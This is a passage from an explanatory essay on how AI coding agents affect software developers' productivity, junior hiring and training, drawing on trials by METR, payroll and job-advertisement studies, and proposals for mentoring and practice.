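where ε, the elasticity of demand, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the work takes 20% less time (a = 0.8), an elasticity of 0.5 means 11% fewer engineers, and an elasticity of 1.5 means 12% more. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, thinks demand for software is elastic. It argues that past gains in productivity brought lower prices, a flood of new products and more developers. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of an empty profession, but it doesn't say whether the extra jobs will go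 to beginners.

### Trials with experienced developers

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has twice tried to test how much AI speeds up experienced developers. In early 2025, it had 16 of them do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

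METR began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier one, and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February 2026, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR distrusts these estimates and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers would not work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose this developer has one such task and another that takes ten hours by hand and nine with AI. If only the second task enters the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Over both tasks, the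 saving is 19 hours out of 30, or 63%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

Nearly all these developers were veterans, with a median of ten years' experience, so the trials can't show whether experience is worth more with AI than without it. They do show how quickly developers stop wanting to work without AI. One compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR did not test whether developers' ability to work without AI had also changed.

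### Beginners gain speed and lose openings

Experiments that give everyone the same task usually find that less experienced people gain most from AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) cites five such experiments. The beginners who built zic-zac-zoe with an agent fit this pattern.

Participants in such experiments don't have to work out the requirements, so the experiments mostly measure the part of the job that agents do best. For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) spoke to ten engineers with no more than a year's experience and ten with at least five about their daily work. On familiar tasks, both groups kept control by giving the AI small, narrow instructions. On unfamiliar ones, the juniors tended either to rely on it too much or to avoid it, and had little intuition to help them when it went wrong, while the seniors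 used it for ideas or for low-level work. The comparison is loose, because only the juniors did a set task with an agent, but it suggests that AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors more in producing code than in knowing what to do with it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger explain why employers may want fewer juniors even if juniors gain the most speed from AI tools. Suppose the online shop has 40 hours of junior work a week. An agent takes over 16 of those hours and lets the junior do the other 24 hours' work in 16. The junior is now much more productive, but the shop needs only 16 hours of junior time. To fill the rest of the junior's week, it has to build more software or give the junior some of the seniors' work.

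One study compared job advertisements at companies that had adopted generative AI with those at companies that had not. After 2023, the adopters increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for juniors, but seniors' tasks did not measurably move into them. This suggests that companies have not shifted much senior work to juniors.

### Fewer young developers

Employment of programmers as a whole has kept growing, but more slowly. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve, followed the occupations that depend most on programming. Employment in them grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and has grown by about 1% a year since. Some of the slowdown came from the industries where programmers work, so Crane and Soto calculated how employment would have grown if programmers had kept a constant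 share of the jobs in each industry. After this adjustment, growth was still about three percentage points a year lower than before.

The young have done much worse than the average. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford use records from ADP, a company that runs other companies' payrolls, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do and divide them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. The shortfall is

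1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. It arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them.

Software developers are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In conference slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022. The July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still shows a large fall for that group, smaller falls for the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

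Hosseini and Lichtinger reach a similar result from the employers' side, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 280,000 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to non-adopters, by about 9% after six quarters, again mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment showed no break in its trend.

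Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Among software developers, pay rose somewhat faster for 22- to 25-year-olds than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the gap later shrank.

So far, young developers look more like the accounting clerks than the inventory clerks, contrary to Autor and Thompson's prediction. Fewer have jobs, but those who do have kept their pay. One possible explanation is that routine code was the simple part of the occupation, and employers now want beginners who can already do the rest. But employers rarely cut base pay, even when demand falls. Average pay also rises if companies stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners, and ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software.

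The newcomers Autor and Thompson expected may also exist without appearing in these figures, since a salesperson who builds a working tool with an agent is still listed on the payroll as a salesperson.

### What else changed in 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but other factors may also have reduced hiring around that time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train young workers. A change in US tax law stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money, which may have discouraged them from hiring developers.

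Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The table gives the difference between the two groups in how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
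| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates appear to explain almost nothing, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Education explains up to half. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. After all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from roughly −19 to +3 points, so chance could explain what remains.

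The pandemic further complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations boomed until mid-2020 and have since lost about 30 points relative to the others. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, leaving about 17 that its end can't explain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but two in a national census survey. The two sources agree closely, though, on professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work.

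Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without computer occupations and without technology companies, and the gap remained. This is good evidence that a slump in technology didn't cause the whole pattern. It is weaker evidence about developers, because the slump and the tax change could still have reduced young developers' employment, in addition to any effect of AI.

Timing is the other difficulty. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior employment began falling in the first quarter of 2023, when the tools could do little of a junior engineer's job. They suggest that companies cut hiring in anticipation of what AI would do, and note that the fall may prove temporary if those companies expected too much. On the *Canaries dashboard*, the Stanford lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks other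 causes were probably behind the earlier falls.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young developers since about 2024, though probably by less than the raw figure of 20% suggests. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. If higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring were the only causes, the decline should have levelled off by now.

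Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable. In their data, experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on practice. What Naur called the theory of a program is also knowledge gained through practice. But Autor and Thompson warn that such knowledge may not protect people for long, because today's models can learn it too.

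### How a junior becomes a senior

A senior engineer at the shop might once have asked a newcomer to find out why the monthly accounts were a penny short. A mistake on such a small job would have done little harm, and the newcomer would have learned how the checkout, the refund code and the accounts fit together. Now the senior engineer can give the job to an AI agent, and the newcomer may miss that chance to learn.

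For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon conducted interviews in March 2026 with six senior engineers in South Korea and eight people about to enter the profession. They found that AI was moving entry-level tasks into work that seniors do with an agent, which they call absorption. They draw on research into apprenticeship, in which newcomers start with small, low-risk tasks alongside experienced people and gradually take on more. They also cite the psychologist Manu Kapur, who found that learners who struggle with a problem and fail before being taught the solution often understand it better afterwards, so an easy start can be a sign that somebody is learning little.

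Yu and Moon think nobody involved is likely to correct this alone. Using AI for coursework is now so normal at university that a student who wants to struggle with a problem has little choice about using it. Senior and junior engineers also see the change differently, so neither group pushes for a remedy.

South Korea is probably an extreme case. Its big technology companies used to hire new graduates in large groups and have mostly stopped, and only 4.4% of IT job advertisements were for entry-level positions. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts. The eight juniors were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work, so they could describe what they feared or had heard about entry-level jobs, but not what happens in them.

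The employed juniors in Feng and colleagues' study described impostor syndrome and a feeling that they had accomplished little. They took basic questions to AI but still went to colleagues to understand the context of their work. Company rules, rather than their own preferences, mostly determined how much control they had over their use of AI.

### Who pays for the training

Companies have rarely thought of juniors' routine work as training, because the work was worth doing anyway. Suppose a junior costs a company £40,000 a year and takes up £15,000 of seniors' time, but does routine work worth £50,000. The company loses £5,000 in the first year and soon makes it back. If an AI agent can do the same work for £5,000, the junior's work is worth only £5,000, and the company loses £50,000 in the first year. The junior would have to stay for years to repay that, and might leave for a competitor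 as soon as they were useful.

Each company would then do better to hire people whom others have trained, but as Autor and Thompson point out, they can't all do that. The shortage of seniors would take time to appear. Feng and colleagues define a senior as someone with at least five years' experience, so a company that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 would not notice the missing seniors until 2028. It may not need them if agents can do a senior's work by then.

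Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic about training beginners, because other professions train people whose work doesn't pay for itself, through medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators. They expect similar arrangements in software if experienced engineers stay valuable enough, though beginners may have to work unpaid or pay for their own training.

Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, both at Microsoft, propose pairing beginners with experienced engineers as mentors. This is close to what Naur thought newcomers to a program needed, and it fits what the juniors in Feng and colleagues' study said about going to people for context. The obstacle is that mentoring takes up the time of the people whom agents have made most productive.

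Feng and colleagues suggest a form of mentoring that takes less effort, in which seniors review a junior's prompts along with the code. The junior records and justifies the important prompts, and the senior checks that the reasoning is the junior's own. Five seniors in the study read the juniors' prompt histories without knowing whose they were, and the researchers think such records can help a mentor see how a junior thinks. A mentor can learn more from a prompt that asks only for the error to go away than from the finished fix. Feng and colleagues did not test whether juniors learn more when seniors review their prompts.

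AI could also do some of the teaching. *Agents That Teach* presents SHIELD, a system that runs alongside a coding agent, which reports what it changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. Other agents look for an idea in the change that the developer may not know, ask a question about it, and offer a short lesson if the answer is poor. In the paper's example, a coding agent changes how a program retries failed payment messages, and SHIELD asks the developer to explain the main idea behind the new method.

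The questions wait in a queue, so developers can answer them when they like without being interrupted. But those who most need the lessons may never open the queue, especially if a manager is counting finished tasks. The lessons also rely on the coding agent's own account of its reasons, which may be wrong. SHIELD is a prototype and has not yet been tested on users. The best reason for hope is the trial with high-school maths students, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by one that gave answers.

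Practising without AI has more support, at least for people learning something new, as Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest. But practice takes time, and METR could not persuade many experienced developers to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour and on work they had chosen themselves.

A company could make the practice more worthwhile by using its own past bugs. The shop could restore the code from the day a customer complained of being charged twice, and ask each new engineer to find the cause without an agent. A senior engineer who knows the answer could watch and ask questions. The exercise would work like a flight simulator for the shop's own system, so a trainee could fail without harming customers. It would have to happen during working hours, as simulator training does for pilots, because an engineer who practises by hand while colleagues use agents will look slow.
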